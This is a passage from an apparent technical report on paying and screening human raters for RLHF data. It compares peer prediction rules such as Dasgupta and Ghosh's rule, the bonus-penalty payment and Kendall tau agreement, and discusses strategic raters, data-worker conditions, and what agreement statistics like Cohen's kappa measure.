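In the running example, suppose an honest rater shares 100 replies with one honest peer. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, full effort raises the rater's average score by 0.065 points compared with guessing at the usual frequencies. The average score has a standard deviation of about 0.042, so the sensitivity is about 1.55. The sensitivity is also about 1.55 for the peer truth serum, and about 1.39 for output agreement.

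Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) raise a related concern about fairness in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*. They use "measurement integrity" to mean how well the reward each rater actually receives reflects the quality of that rater's reports. They point out that giving a student an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as giving the student a B.

Researchers simulated a class in which each student grades four pieces of work per assignment, and also used more than 10,000 real peer grades from four semesters of a university algorithms course. Most peer prediction rules measured grading quality worse than simple baselines did, such as rewarding students for being close to the average grade. The rules that measured quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting. Adding a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability made some rules both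 better at measuring quality and less vulnerable to strategic reporting.

The course data may make the baseline look better than it is, because an algorithm that used peer grades had set some of the final grades that the researchers treated as correct. The simulation doesn't have this problem, since the true grades were known, and it gave similar results. The findings may not apply to a company whose raters judge thousands of items, since chance plays a large part when each assignment has four grades.

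Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, prove that sensitivity and measurement integrity rise and fall together if there are many raters and their scores follow bell curves. In a simple example, two raters compete for one prize. The quality of each rater's work has a standard deviation of 1 around their effort, and the scoring rule adds noise with a standard deviation of σ. Sensitivity and the correlation between score and quality are then both

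1/√(σ² + 1).

The prize needed to sustain a given effort is inversely proportional to this sensitivity, as long as the prize also covers the raters' costs. If noisy scoring halves the sensitivity, the requester must double the prize.

### What a peer score is worth in checks

Sensitivity is hard to interpret on its own, so Xu and colleagues convert it into an equivalent amount of checking. The spot-check equivalence of a peer prediction rule is the share of items a requester would have to check at random to do equally well. A value of 1 means the rule is as good as checking everything, and 0 means it is no better than paying people at random.

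In the running example, one random check has a sensitivity of 0.27, and k checks have a sensitivity of 0.27 × √k. Comparing 100 replies with one peer is therefore about as informative as 33 random checks under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule or the peer truth serum, and 26 under output agreement. If half of the checked replies are harmful, each check has a sensitivity of 0.75, so about four checks are as informative as all 100 comparisons.

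Xu and colleagues simulated 50 raters who each judged 50 items, with five raters per item and four possible answers. They took the raters' accuracy at full effort from a real Mechanical Turk dataset. At 60% effort, output agreement and the peer truth serum did better than checking 60% of the items. Correlated agreement and two rules based on mutual information did about as well as checking slightly less than 50%. The determinant rule has a strong theoretical guarantee, but it did poorly because its scores were very noisy.

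These figures look much better for peer prediction than Gao and colleagues' theorem does, and Xu and colleagues say the figures refute or at least qualify the claim that peer prediction "makes things worse". But the two papers address different problems. Gao and colleagues want to prevent raters from doing better by coordinating on a cue. Xu and colleagues assume that everyone reports honestly and already makes a certain effort, and ask how much it costs to keep them at that level. Peer scores can be a cheap way to maintain good work even if they don't prevent coordination.

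Spot-check equivalence assumes that raters report honestly. In the running example, output agreement is equivalent to 26 checks, even though a rater earns more by always saying "safe" than by reading. A requester should therefore use the measure only to compare rules that already pay raters more for honest reporting.

Xu and colleagues offer two ways to estimate how sensitive scores are to effort. If the requester has trusted answers for a sample of items, it can measure how closely raters' scores follow the quality of their reports. Without trusted answers, it can randomly alter some of a rater's reports to imitate lower effort and see how far the score falls. The second method costs less, but the requester can't use it to distinguish quality from reliance on a shared cue. If every rater based their reports on whether the word "however" appeared, altering a few reports would sharply reduce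 the matches between raters, and the requester would conclude that the scores were highly sensitive to effort. Even a small set of trusted answers would reveal the mistake, because high-scoring raters would match those answers no more often than chance.

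## Rewarding agreement on preference comparisons

In the running example, raters who wanted to match their peers could default to "safe", because most replies are safe. In RLHF, raters usually judge which of two replies is better. If the requester shows the replies in random order, the first is better as often as the second, so neither answer is more popular.

Suppose careful raters pick the better reply 80% of the time. Two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons, the same rate as in the running example. A rater who always picks the first reply matches a careful peer 50% of the time, compared with 74% for a rater who always said "safe" in that example. Under plain output agreement, reading therefore raises the chance of a match by 18 percentage points. If reading costs a rater 10 cents' worth of effort, the requester must pay about 56 cents per match to make reading worthwhile,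 or 38 cents per comparison on average.

More generally, let p be the share of careful raters who would choose the first reply. It varies between comparisons and averages one half, because the order is random. A rater who prefers the first reply should expect a peer to agree with probability

1/2 + 2 × Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p. This is above one half unless every comparison is a tie, so judgements are self-dominating and an honest answer is the likeliest match.

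The size of the incentive depends on how clear the comparisons are. If raters always split 90 to 10 one way or the other, a rater expects a peer to agree 82% of the time. If they split 60 to 40, expected agreement falls to 52%, and the requester would have to pay $5 per match to make reading worthwhile.

The requester also has to shuffle the replies separately for each rater and check which reply the rater chose, not its position. If everyone saw the same order, raters could match every time by always choosing the first reply.

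### Three replies and three raters

Output agreement requires two raters for every comparison. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment that can score a rater even if nobody else judges the same pair. Earlier multi-item rules also use answers to other items, but they assume that the items are unrelated. Comparisons that share a reply are related, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. The new rule, called the bonus-penalty payment, makes use of that link:

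1. Ann compares reply A with reply B.
2. Ben compares a third reply, C, with B.
3. Carol compares C with A.
4. The requester records each answer as 1 if the rater prefers the reply named first here, and −1 otherwise.
5. Ann's payment is (Ann × Ben) − (Ann × Carol).

Ann therefore gains by agreeing with Ben and loses by agreeing with Carol. If she prefers A, A is probably good and B is probably poor, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. This makes Ben more likely than Carol to give the same answer as Ann.

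Ben and Carol can also be seen as ranking A and B indirectly. If Ben prefers C to B and Carol prefers A to C, their answers put A above B. Ann then earns 2 points for choosing A and loses 2 for choosing B. If C beats both A and B or loses to both, their answers don't rank A and B, and Ann earns nothing.

Suppose the best of the three replies has a score 1.1 higher than the middle one, which has a score 1.1 higher than the worst. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters prefer the best to the middle reply, and the middle to the worst, 75% of the time each, and they prefer the best to the worst 90% of the time. Before reading, Ann doesn't know which reply is which. If all three raters are honest, she earns 2 points about 30% of the time and loses 2 points about 11% of the time, for an average of 0.37 points. If she guesses, she averages zero. The requester must pay about 27 cents per point to cover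 10 cents of effort.

To make sure that nobody owes money, the requester can add 2 points to every payment, which raises the average from 10 cents to about 65 cents per comparison. (The paper suggests adding 1 point, but the lowest possible payment is −2.)

Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium and pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except one in which everyone reverses their answers. If everyone gives the same answer regardless of the replies, Ann agrees with both peers and earns zero. Equilibria in which raters use different strategies might pay more, but they think these would take too much coordination to arise naturally.

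They also prove that the rule is essentially unique. Suppose the requester knows only that Ben is more likely than Carol to agree with Ann, whichever answer she gives. The only payments that make honesty strictly best for Ann in every such case are the bonus-penalty payment and versions of it that change the scale or add an amount she can't influence.

In practice, a company with two replies to a prompt would need a third, and raters would have to compare all three pairs. The researchers show how to extend any set of comparisons so that every pair belongs to such a triangle, using at most six times as many comparisons.

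### How consistent preferences have to be

The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if raters prefer A to B more than half the time, and B to C more than half the time, they must prefer A to C more often than they prefer A to B or B to C. The Bradley-Terry model has this property because the gap in score between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The proof also assumes that the replies are interchangeable before anyone reads them and that it makes no difference which rater gets which pair.

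A weaker kind of transitivity isn't enough to ensure that the rule rewards honesty. In the paper's counterexample, raters prefer the best reply to the middle one 90% of the time and the middle one to the worst 90% of the time, but prefer the best to the worst only 60% of the time. An honest rater would then lose 0.21 points on average and could gain 0.21 by reversing every answer. With the other two figures at 90%, honest answers earn points on average only if raters prefer the best to the worst more than 70% of the time. Strong transitivity would require more than 90%, so the rule can still reward honesty under some violations of it.

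Tests with real preferences support this. In the SUSHI dataset, 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. Chen, Feng and Yu treated these rankings as honest and calculated each person's average earnings over 100 random draws of three kinds of sushi and two peers. They focused on 249 women of similar age who had grown up in the same part of Japan. In this group, only 69% of the possible sets of three kinds met the strong condition, but 76% of the women would have had positive earnings. About half would have if everyone had answered at random. Among all 5,000 people, 78.5% would have had positive earnings.

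The average payment was about 0.14 points in both cases. Even over 100 comparisons, more than a fifth of people would have earned nothing or lost money by reporting their true preferences.

### Rewarding agreement between rankings

The same three researchers and Grant Schoenebeck returned to simple agreement in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. Their rule asks each rater to rank several replies and compares the rankings by Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. If there are M replies and the distance is d, a rater scores

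M(M − 1)/2 − 2d

against each peer. The rater gains a point for every pair on which they agree and loses one for every pair on which they disagree. If Ann ranks three replies A, B, C and Ben ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1. With only two replies, the rule is output agreement with a penalty for mismatches.

The main assumption is that raters' impressions are stochastically order-consistent. This means that if reply A really is better than reply B, any set of impressions in which A seems better than B must be more likely than the otherwise identical set with the impressions of A and B swapped. Replies must again be interchangeable before anyone reads them, but some raters can be more accurate than others.

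The assumption holds if an impression is the reply's true quality plus an error that follows a bell curve. It can fail if extreme errors are common. Chen and colleagues give an example with true values of 0 and 2 and errors from a distribution with many extreme values. In that example, impressions of −5 and −4, which are in the right order, are about 12% less likely than −4 and −5, which are in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues also prove that whenever the assumption fails, there is a case in which no sensible fixed rule for scoring one ranking against another makes honesty an equilibrium.

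If the condition holds, a rater who thinks A is better than B should expect a peer to agree, even given everything else the rater noticed. To show that honesty is best, the researchers start with any false ranking and repeatedly swap neighbouring replies that are in the wrong order until the ranking is honest. Each swap changes only one comparison and never lowers the chance of reaching any given score. Honesty therefore stochastically dominates every other strategy when peers are honest, so the guarantee also covers raters who dislike risk or want a bonus for reaching some threshold.

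It also covers raters whose impressions are much richer than the ranking they hand in. Such raters were a problem with the labels "harmful" and "safe" because payments could shift the line between the two, but a ranking has no such line. The requester can also ask for a fixed number of top replies, and the rule then rewards raters for choosing the same ones. If two raters each choose three replies out of ten and have two in common, they score 10 × 2 − 3 × 3 = 11, while random choices average zero. This is equivalent to enforced agreement, which also fixes how often a rater gives each answer.

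Raters don't have to rank every reply, but the requester can only score a pair that at least two people have ranked. The bonus-penalty payment doesn't have this restriction, so it suits a company that wants to assign few raters to each pair.

### Tests on simulated raters and sushi

Chen and colleagues ran 600 simulations in which 25 raters each ranked 30 items. In one version, both true quality and raters' errors followed bell curves with a variance of 1. Two honest raters then agree on two thirds of the 435 pairs, so they average 145 points when scored against each other, while someone who ranks at random averages zero. Honest rankings were more likely than random ones to reach any given score, as the theory predicts. The same was true in a second version, which generated rankings by making random changes to a correct one.

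The researchers also compared how sensitive different rules are to the quality of a rater's work. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau rule was the most sensitive of those tested, which included enforced agreement, the determinant rule and the bonus-penalty payment. Part of this advantage probably comes from using every pair in the rankings, while enforced agreement reduces each item to a yes or a no.

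One test used real preferences from groups of 25 people drawn from the SUSHI data. People's own rankings generally scored better than random ones, though not at every threshold. Neighbouring items in one person's ranking were then swapped between 0 and 45 times, and the average payment fell as the ranking became more scrambled.

They also tried replacing one person's ranking with a partly shuffled version, a fixed ranking unrelated to that person's tastes, and an exact reversal. They don't report what would happen if someone submitted the ranking they expected to be most popular. In the sushi data, that strategy would do better than answering honestly. The majority's preferences are transitive for every set of three kinds of sushi, so one ranking follows the majority on every pair, and no other ranking agrees with a random person more often.

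This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that raters don't know in advance which items are popular. The assumption is implausible for familiar foods and more plausible for chatbot replies nobody has seen before. But raters can learn what kinds of reply other people tend to like.

### Raters with opposed tastes

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long reply. Everyone knows that 30% of raters prefer shorter replies and 70% prefer longer ones, and each rater always follows their own taste. Ann prefers shorter replies.

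Under the bonus-penalty payment, Ann compares the short reply with the long one, while Ben and Carol each compare one of these with the medium reply. If both peers share her taste, which happens 9% of the time, she earns 2 points for choosing the short reply. If both have the opposite taste, which happens 49% of the time, she loses 2. If only one shares her taste, she earns nothing. On average, she therefore loses 0.8 points by honestly choosing the short reply and would earn 0.8 by choosing the long one. Under the Kendall tau rule, she averages −1.2 points against each peer if she ranks the replies honestly and 1.2 if she reverses her ranking.

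If all the raters who prefer shorter replies, like Ann, hide their preference, the company will record a unanimous preference for longer replies even though the real split is 70 to 30. The reward model will then learn to penalise short replies much more heavily than it should.

Chen, Feng and Yu acknowledge this problem and give a similar example of mobile phone buyers, some of whom want the latest technology while others want something cheap and easy to use. They think it is reasonable to assume that raters are similar when judging the quality of chatbot replies, but less so when giving political opinions. Whether the assumption is reasonable for chatbot replies depends on what the company means by quality, because raters may agree about which reply has better grammar but disagree about which is more helpful.

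The same paper describes a version of the bonus-penalty payment for social networks that could help. A person gains by agreeing with a friend and loses by agreeing with a stranger. If friends share Ann's answer 80% of the time and strangers 30%, she averages 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 point by answering honestly, even though most people disagree with her. The researchers tried this on 1,892 users of Last.fm, a music website. Users who truthfully said whether they listened to Lady Gaga would have averaged 0.37 points. A company using this version would first have to find out which of its raters think alike.

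### Ranking replies by length

Shuffling the replies stops raters from coordinating on position, but they can still coordinate on length. If length is unrelated to quality and the other raters all pick the longer reply, an honest rater earns much less than they do. The table uses the earlier example, in which raters prefer the best reply to the worst 90% of the time.

| Rule | Honest raters' average score | Score if everyone answers by length |
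|---|---|---|
| Agreement on one pair (1 for a match, −1 for a mismatch) | 0.38 | 1 |
| Bonus-penalty payment | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Kendall tau with three replies, per peer | 1.14 | 3 |

The bonus-penalty payment limits what Ann gains by answering by length, because she earns nothing unless the third reply falls between the other two in length. But this strategy still pays nearly twice as much as answering honestly and takes almost no effort.

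Chen and colleagues prove that honesty pays more under the Kendall tau rule than any other combination of strategies, apart from everyone reversing their rankings. But the result covers only strategies that depend on a rater's impressions of quality and treat all items alike. It excludes strategies that use an outside ordering of the items, such as by length. The researchers acknowledge this with the example of people asked to rank peer reviews by quality who instead rank them by the reviewers' institutions.

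One suggestion is that a company could shuffle and rephrase the replies separately for each rater. Rewriting every reply to the same length would remove length as a cue, but it would also remove evidence of any real preference for shorter replies. Rewriting might also introduce or correct mistakes.

Length can also bring back a majority answer without any coordination. Suppose the longer reply is better 85% of the time, raters know this, and they judge correctly 80% of the time. A rater who thinks the shorter reply is better should expect only 45% of honest peers to agree, so the best strategy is to choose the longer reply every time, just as it was to answer "safe" in the running example.

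Raters may also share a bias without meaning to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form preferences on the spot from cues in the context. They found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematically biased in particular directions. If the same cue misleads many raters, their errors will no longer favour the true order, and a rule that pays for agreement will reward them for the shared mistake.

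### Raters who want to steer the model

A rater may want to steer the trained model rather than save effort. Such a rater could read every reply carefully and then lie about which is better. The bonus-penalty and Kendall tau guarantees don't cover this case because they assume that raters care only about their scores, not about what the company does with their answers.

Agreement payments make lying costly. In the example where careful raters are right 80% of the time, a lie reduces the chance of a match from 68% to 32%. At 56 cents per match, that costs the rater 20 cents on average, so a rater who values influencing the model at more than 20 cents per comparison will still lie. The cost falls if other raters favor the same kind of reply. If more than about 26% of a rater's peers always choose the more concise reply, choosing it pays better than honesty, even for a rater who doesn't want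 to steer the model.

The best way for a rater to distort the model depends on how the company combines raters' answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) showing that when raters differ in ways the company can't observe, standard preference learning works like a Borda count, which scores each option by how many alternatives voters rank below it. Voters can manipulate a Borda count by burying a rival. If Ann's favourite is A and its main competitor is B, she can help A by claiming that C is better than B, even if she thinks C is the worst of the three.

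Raters can also exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) models raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so someone with a weak preference chooses less consistently than someone with a strong one. A rater who slightly prefers concise replies, by 0.4 points, would honestly choose them 60% of the time. If the rater acts as though the gap were 2 points, they will choose concise replies 88% of the time and have more influence on the model. In this setting, exaggerating more always helps the rater more, so there is no optimal amount of exaggeration.

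A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the others submit. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this standard to RLHF, along with a weaker version that allows raters a small gain from lying. In the paper, the company aims for a model that gives people the highest average benefit, but this goal can conflict with giving raters a reason to be honest.

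Suppose three raters want replies of 100 words and two want 300. If the company uses the average, replies will have 180 words. But one of the two can claim to want 900 words and raise the average to 300, the length that rater wants. If the company uses the median, replies will have 100 words however much those two exaggerate, so they gain nothing by lying. But the median doesn't take into account how far the result is from what they want. If a miss of 200 words is four times as bad as a miss of 100, the group would have been better off with 180 words, the average of the honest answers.

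In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) reward accurate raters with influence instead of money. Raters state how likely it is that one reply is better, and the company combines their answers using weights that start equal. After each round, the company checks the answers against the truth and adjusts each rater's weight according to accuracy, so a rater who lies to gain influence loses it later.

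They prove that this makes honesty worthwhile, and that the total loss from not knowing the best rater in advance grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The average loss may never disappear with the median or with a common method that estimates raters' reliability without knowing the truth.

But Hao and Duan's method relies on eventually learning the truth. In their example, raters compare two statements about whether a road is congested, and sensors in the road later settle the question. There is no similar way to settle which of two jokes is funnier. A company could instead base raters' weights on golden questions, but these need clear answers. A rater who wanted to steer the model could answer the clear questions honestly, build up influence, and lie only where people disagree.

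## Rater agreement in the data that trains AI systems

Companies that train AI systems already compare raters with one another, mostly to decide who may work and which answers to keep. Those decisions affect raters' income, so they can create the same incentives as a direct payment for agreement.

### How developers use agreement

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it chose raters partly by how often their judgements matched those of its researchers. *HPSv3* (2025), which describes a reward model for AI-generated images, used a similar entrance test. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and applicants had to agree with the artists on at least 16 out of 20 of these pairs. Someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of passing. But a careful applicant who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs has only a 24% chance, so the test also screens out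 people with different taste.

Agreement then helps decide which answers are kept. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot replies from over 6,400 raters. Three to five people judged each comparison on a six-point scale, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero. NVIDIA kept the three answers that were closest together and averaged them. If even those three were more than 2 points apart, it dropped the comparison. The HPSv3 researchers had 9 to 19 people judge each pair of images and trained only on pairs where their measure of confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%.

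Some companies also have raters review each other's work. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by the pseudonymous researcher circe, describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, and corrected an AI model's attempts to solve them. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every problem and its answer. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of the assigned tasks were reviews, which paid $25 and so gave reviewers little reason to look for mistakes.

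A reviewer who sees someone else's answer first isn't giving an independent judgement. Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025* reports on a study in which researchers added a few false error marks to translations before raters reviewed them. Most raters deleted the false marks, but a minority kept about 80% of them. A company that counted every mark a reviewer kept as agreement would have recorded agreement on errors that no rater had found.

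It is unclear whether any AI developer pays raters under a peer prediction rule. The practices described here use agreement to admit and remove raters and to filter answers, not to pay for each match. But a rater who can lose the job for disagreeing too often still has a financial reason to agree.

Suppose the company in the running example compares each rater with the majority of five careful colleagues and removes anyone who matches the majority less than 80% of the time. The majority is right 94.2% of the time, so it marks about 14.6% of replies "harmful". A careful rater matches it 76.5% of the time, while a rater who always says "safe" matches it 85.4% of the time. Over enough replies, the company would remove the careful rater and keep the one who answers "safe" without reading.

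### Working conditions

Raters' accounts suggest that many don't know what their employers are measuring. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The union, which represents workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, ran the study with a partner organisation, TechEquity. Only 14% of respondents said that the standards they had to meet were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted those with complaints, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. Respondents included writers and content moderators as well as raters.

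Employers may have a reason to be vague about their checks, because raters who know exactly how a check works can game it. One worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk said that the platform doesn't explain suspensions because it wants to keep out scammers. But a rater who doesn't know which behaviour pays has no particular reason to work carefully, and may copy whatever seems to keep colleagues employed.

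Time limits can cause raters to lose pay for working carefully. About 69% of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker was paid for only five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. The news site bianet spoke in 2026 to a contractor whose client had sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

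The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour, so five unpaid minutes cost a rater $1.25, far more than the 10 cents of effort in the running example. If careful reading takes five extra minutes, the payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would have to be about $19 per point, instead of $1.54, to make it worthwhile. Paying raters for the time would be a more direct remedy.

Raters can also lose work for making mistakes. In the survey, 31% had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that didn't cover many of the replies she was asked to judge. Contractors who spoke to bianet described colleagues who worried that a single poorly rated task would end their contract. Circe's friend lost his account for an unspecified violation.

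A rater who must reach 97% on questions where careful people often disagree has to learn what the checker will say. A former Outlier worker told the survey's organisers that the company treated subjective projects as objective. The worker was a business expert, and people without that expertise had marked the worker's answers down. When workers appealed, managers sometimes told them to raise their average by doing more tasks instead. An expert in that position can earn more by writing what a layperson would approve.

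According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised replies that they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This may have made it more likely that a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose is compared with raters who can't recognise the error.

Some raters seem to have more opportunity to coordinate than others. Outlier forbids workers to talk to each other on its platform, according to circe, while the contractor who spoke to bianet shared a busy Slack channel with her whole project. Respondents to the survey had typically worked for their employer for a year. The Halloween experiment showed that even a ban on talking may not prevent coordination.

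### What agreement figures measure

Even well-paid experts with plenty of time disagree. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. A comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and the experts made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be right about 82% of the time. But the same 71% could come from experts who consistently follow their own differing tastes, or from less accurate experts who tend to make the same mistakes.

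Raw agreement also depends on how common each answer is. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the running example, raters agree 68% of the time and would agree 61.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is 0.17. In the preference example, raters also agree 68% of the time, but chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.36. The numerator of the formula is the average score of honest raters under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

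*PairPref* (2026), which tests when AI systems should use what they remember about a user's preferences, shows how much percent agreement and kappa can differ. On one question, two people agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010. Both had given one particular answer to almost every item, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. The low kappa doesn't mean that they judged badly, since there were hardly any exceptions to test them on. On another question, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. Among the public datasets that *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) examined, kappa ranged from 0.09 to 0.94.

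Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's data, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They attribute this to strict recruitment, removing weak raters and filtering answers. The filtering alone could produce a similar figure. If five raters chose among the six possible answers at random, at least three would favour the same reply. Any three answers on the same side of the scale are at most 2 points apart, so NVIDIA would never drop the comparison. The three closest answers would have a weighted kappa of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, depending on how one counts the step from −1 to 1.

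NVIDIA's raters were clearly not choosing at random, since reward models trained on their answers scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard tests. But this evidence comes from the test scores, not the agreement figure. To learn how much raters agree, a company has to measure agreement before it removes the answers that disagree.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has the same problem in a check of the released data. The researchers withheld one rater's answer and tested whether the other raters' answers predicted which reply that rater would prefer. The withheld answer favored the same reply as the others 100% of the time when their preference was moderate or strong, and about 96% of the time when it was weak.

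The filter explains much of this. Answers of −2 and 1, for example, are 3 points apart, so the filter would not keep both. Raters in the released data can therefore favour opposite replies only if all three called the difference slight. The researchers warn that their 100% figures don't imply universal agreement. They also found 100% agreement between the final labels and the answers used to produce them, but set this result aside because it wasn't an independent check.

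### Answers without a preference behind them

Raters may also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated the same or a very similar item more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of such cases.

The researchers then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They classed 57% of these as "non-attitudes", meaning the rater had no real opinion. For example, one rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed another 32% as preferences constructed on the spot. In one such case, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced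 or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time.

Wording also affected raters' scores. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. When two prompts had the same meaning, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. That figure comes from 100 raters but only three pairs of prompts, so it may not apply to other material.

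Paying for agreement wouldn't necessarily fix this. If raters learned that everyone gives greetings a score of 50, they would agree perfectly, but the company would still have no evidence that anyone preferred one greeting to another. Paying for more effort may not help either, because effort won't reveal an opinion the rater doesn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so the usual tests for laziness would miss many of them.

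These errors don't fully cancel out. In PluriHarms, harm scores from the more consistent half of raters averaged 13 points higher than those from the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a score of 100 will be very consistent, so a filter for consistency may favour harsh raters as well as thoughtful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether such filtering would improve a reward model. A company could find out more by asking experts to judge the prompts whose verdicts changed.

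### How many raters an item needs

When people hold different opinions, a few raters may not reveal the split. If 60% of people consider a comment toxic, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it harmless 32% of the time. With 15 raters, this still happens 21% of the time. When the majority says "toxic", the comment gets the same label as one that everybody considers toxic.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. The researchers, from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, built a simulation based on real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. It worked as follows:

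1. The simulation assigned each item a share of people who would give each possible answer, and drew a set of human ratings from those shares.
2. It created a model A whose answers followed the same shares, and a model B whose answers mixed them with 10% to 40% noise.
3. It compared both models with the human ratings and tested whether the data could reliably show that A was better.

They repeated this with budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and with 1 to 500 raters per item. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of quality. The reliable design that needed the fewest ratings almost always used more than ten raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), Google's account of the work, concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

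If a company only checks whether a model matches the majority answer, adding items generally helps more than adding raters, but it needs more raters per item to find out whether the model reflects the full range of opinion.

The simulation drew each answer separately, but real raters have habits. A strict rater will be strict on every item, so 20 of that person's ratings contain less information than one rating each from 20 people. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took these habits into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 by one measure on the DICES safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

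These studies concern tests of finished models, and their numbers don't carry over directly to training data. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so it can use items that only one person has judged. But a company that pays ten or more people to judge each test item already has plenty of peers for every rater and could add a peer prediction rule without buying more judgements, though the Bayesian Truth Serum needed at least 12 raters in the running example.

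### Whose judgement raters provide

Whether disagreement is a defect depends on why the company asked people at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have:

- As an **extension** of the designers, raters apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. The designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.
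- As a source of **evidence**, raters help the designers learn something, either a fact (such as whether a dose is correct) or what a community thinks (such as whether people find a joke offensive).
- As an **authority**, raters represent the public and are entitled to help decide how the system behaves. Their answers count because of who they are, even if there is no correct answer.

A single chatbot reply can require raters in all three roles. Raters who check whether it follows company policy act as an extension of the designers, and those who check its medical claims provide evidence. The company might also want to give a representative group some authority over whether the chatbot should be allowed to joke about religion. Coyne therefore recommends splitting the work into separate questions and choosing raters, instructions and checks to suit each one.

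Coyne argues that high agreement is a reasonable goal when raters extend the designers' judgement or provide evidence about facts, because in both cases their answers should converge. It is not a reasonable goal when raters represent a population's views or exercise authority, because a diverse group should be expected to disagree.

Whether it makes sense to pay raters for agreement depends partly on their role. If they are meant to extend the designers' judgement, the designers can settle any question, so the company can pay raters for matching the designers' answers to golden questions. If raters report facts that are expensive to check, peer prediction is more suitable, provided that they make independent mistakes. If the raters' own judgements are meant to be authoritative, paying them to agree gives them a reason to hide disagreement, as paying jurors for a unanimous verdict would.

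The wording of a question greatly affects what the answers show about a community's views. Coyne gives the example of asking whether "most people would find this offensive". Under output agreement, the rater who is offended by the joke loses money if he honestly says so. If the company instead asks what most people think, he can honestly answer "no" and still match his peers. But nearly everyone will then answer "no", and the company won't learn that 20% of people object.

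Companies can also mix the roles without noticing. A company that admits only raters who agree with its researchers has chosen people to extend the researchers' judgement, so it can't present their answers as the public's preferences. NVIDIA's raters came from 77 countries and regions, but NVIDIA required relevant degrees for scientific questions and work experience for programming. Those requirements are sensible for people who provide evidence about code, but they don't make the raters representative of the chatbot's future users.

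### How shared errors reach the model

Combining several raters' answers works well when their mistakes are independent. If five raters are each right 80% of the time, any two of them agree on 68% of items and the majority is right on 94.2%. With nine raters, the majority is right on 98%.

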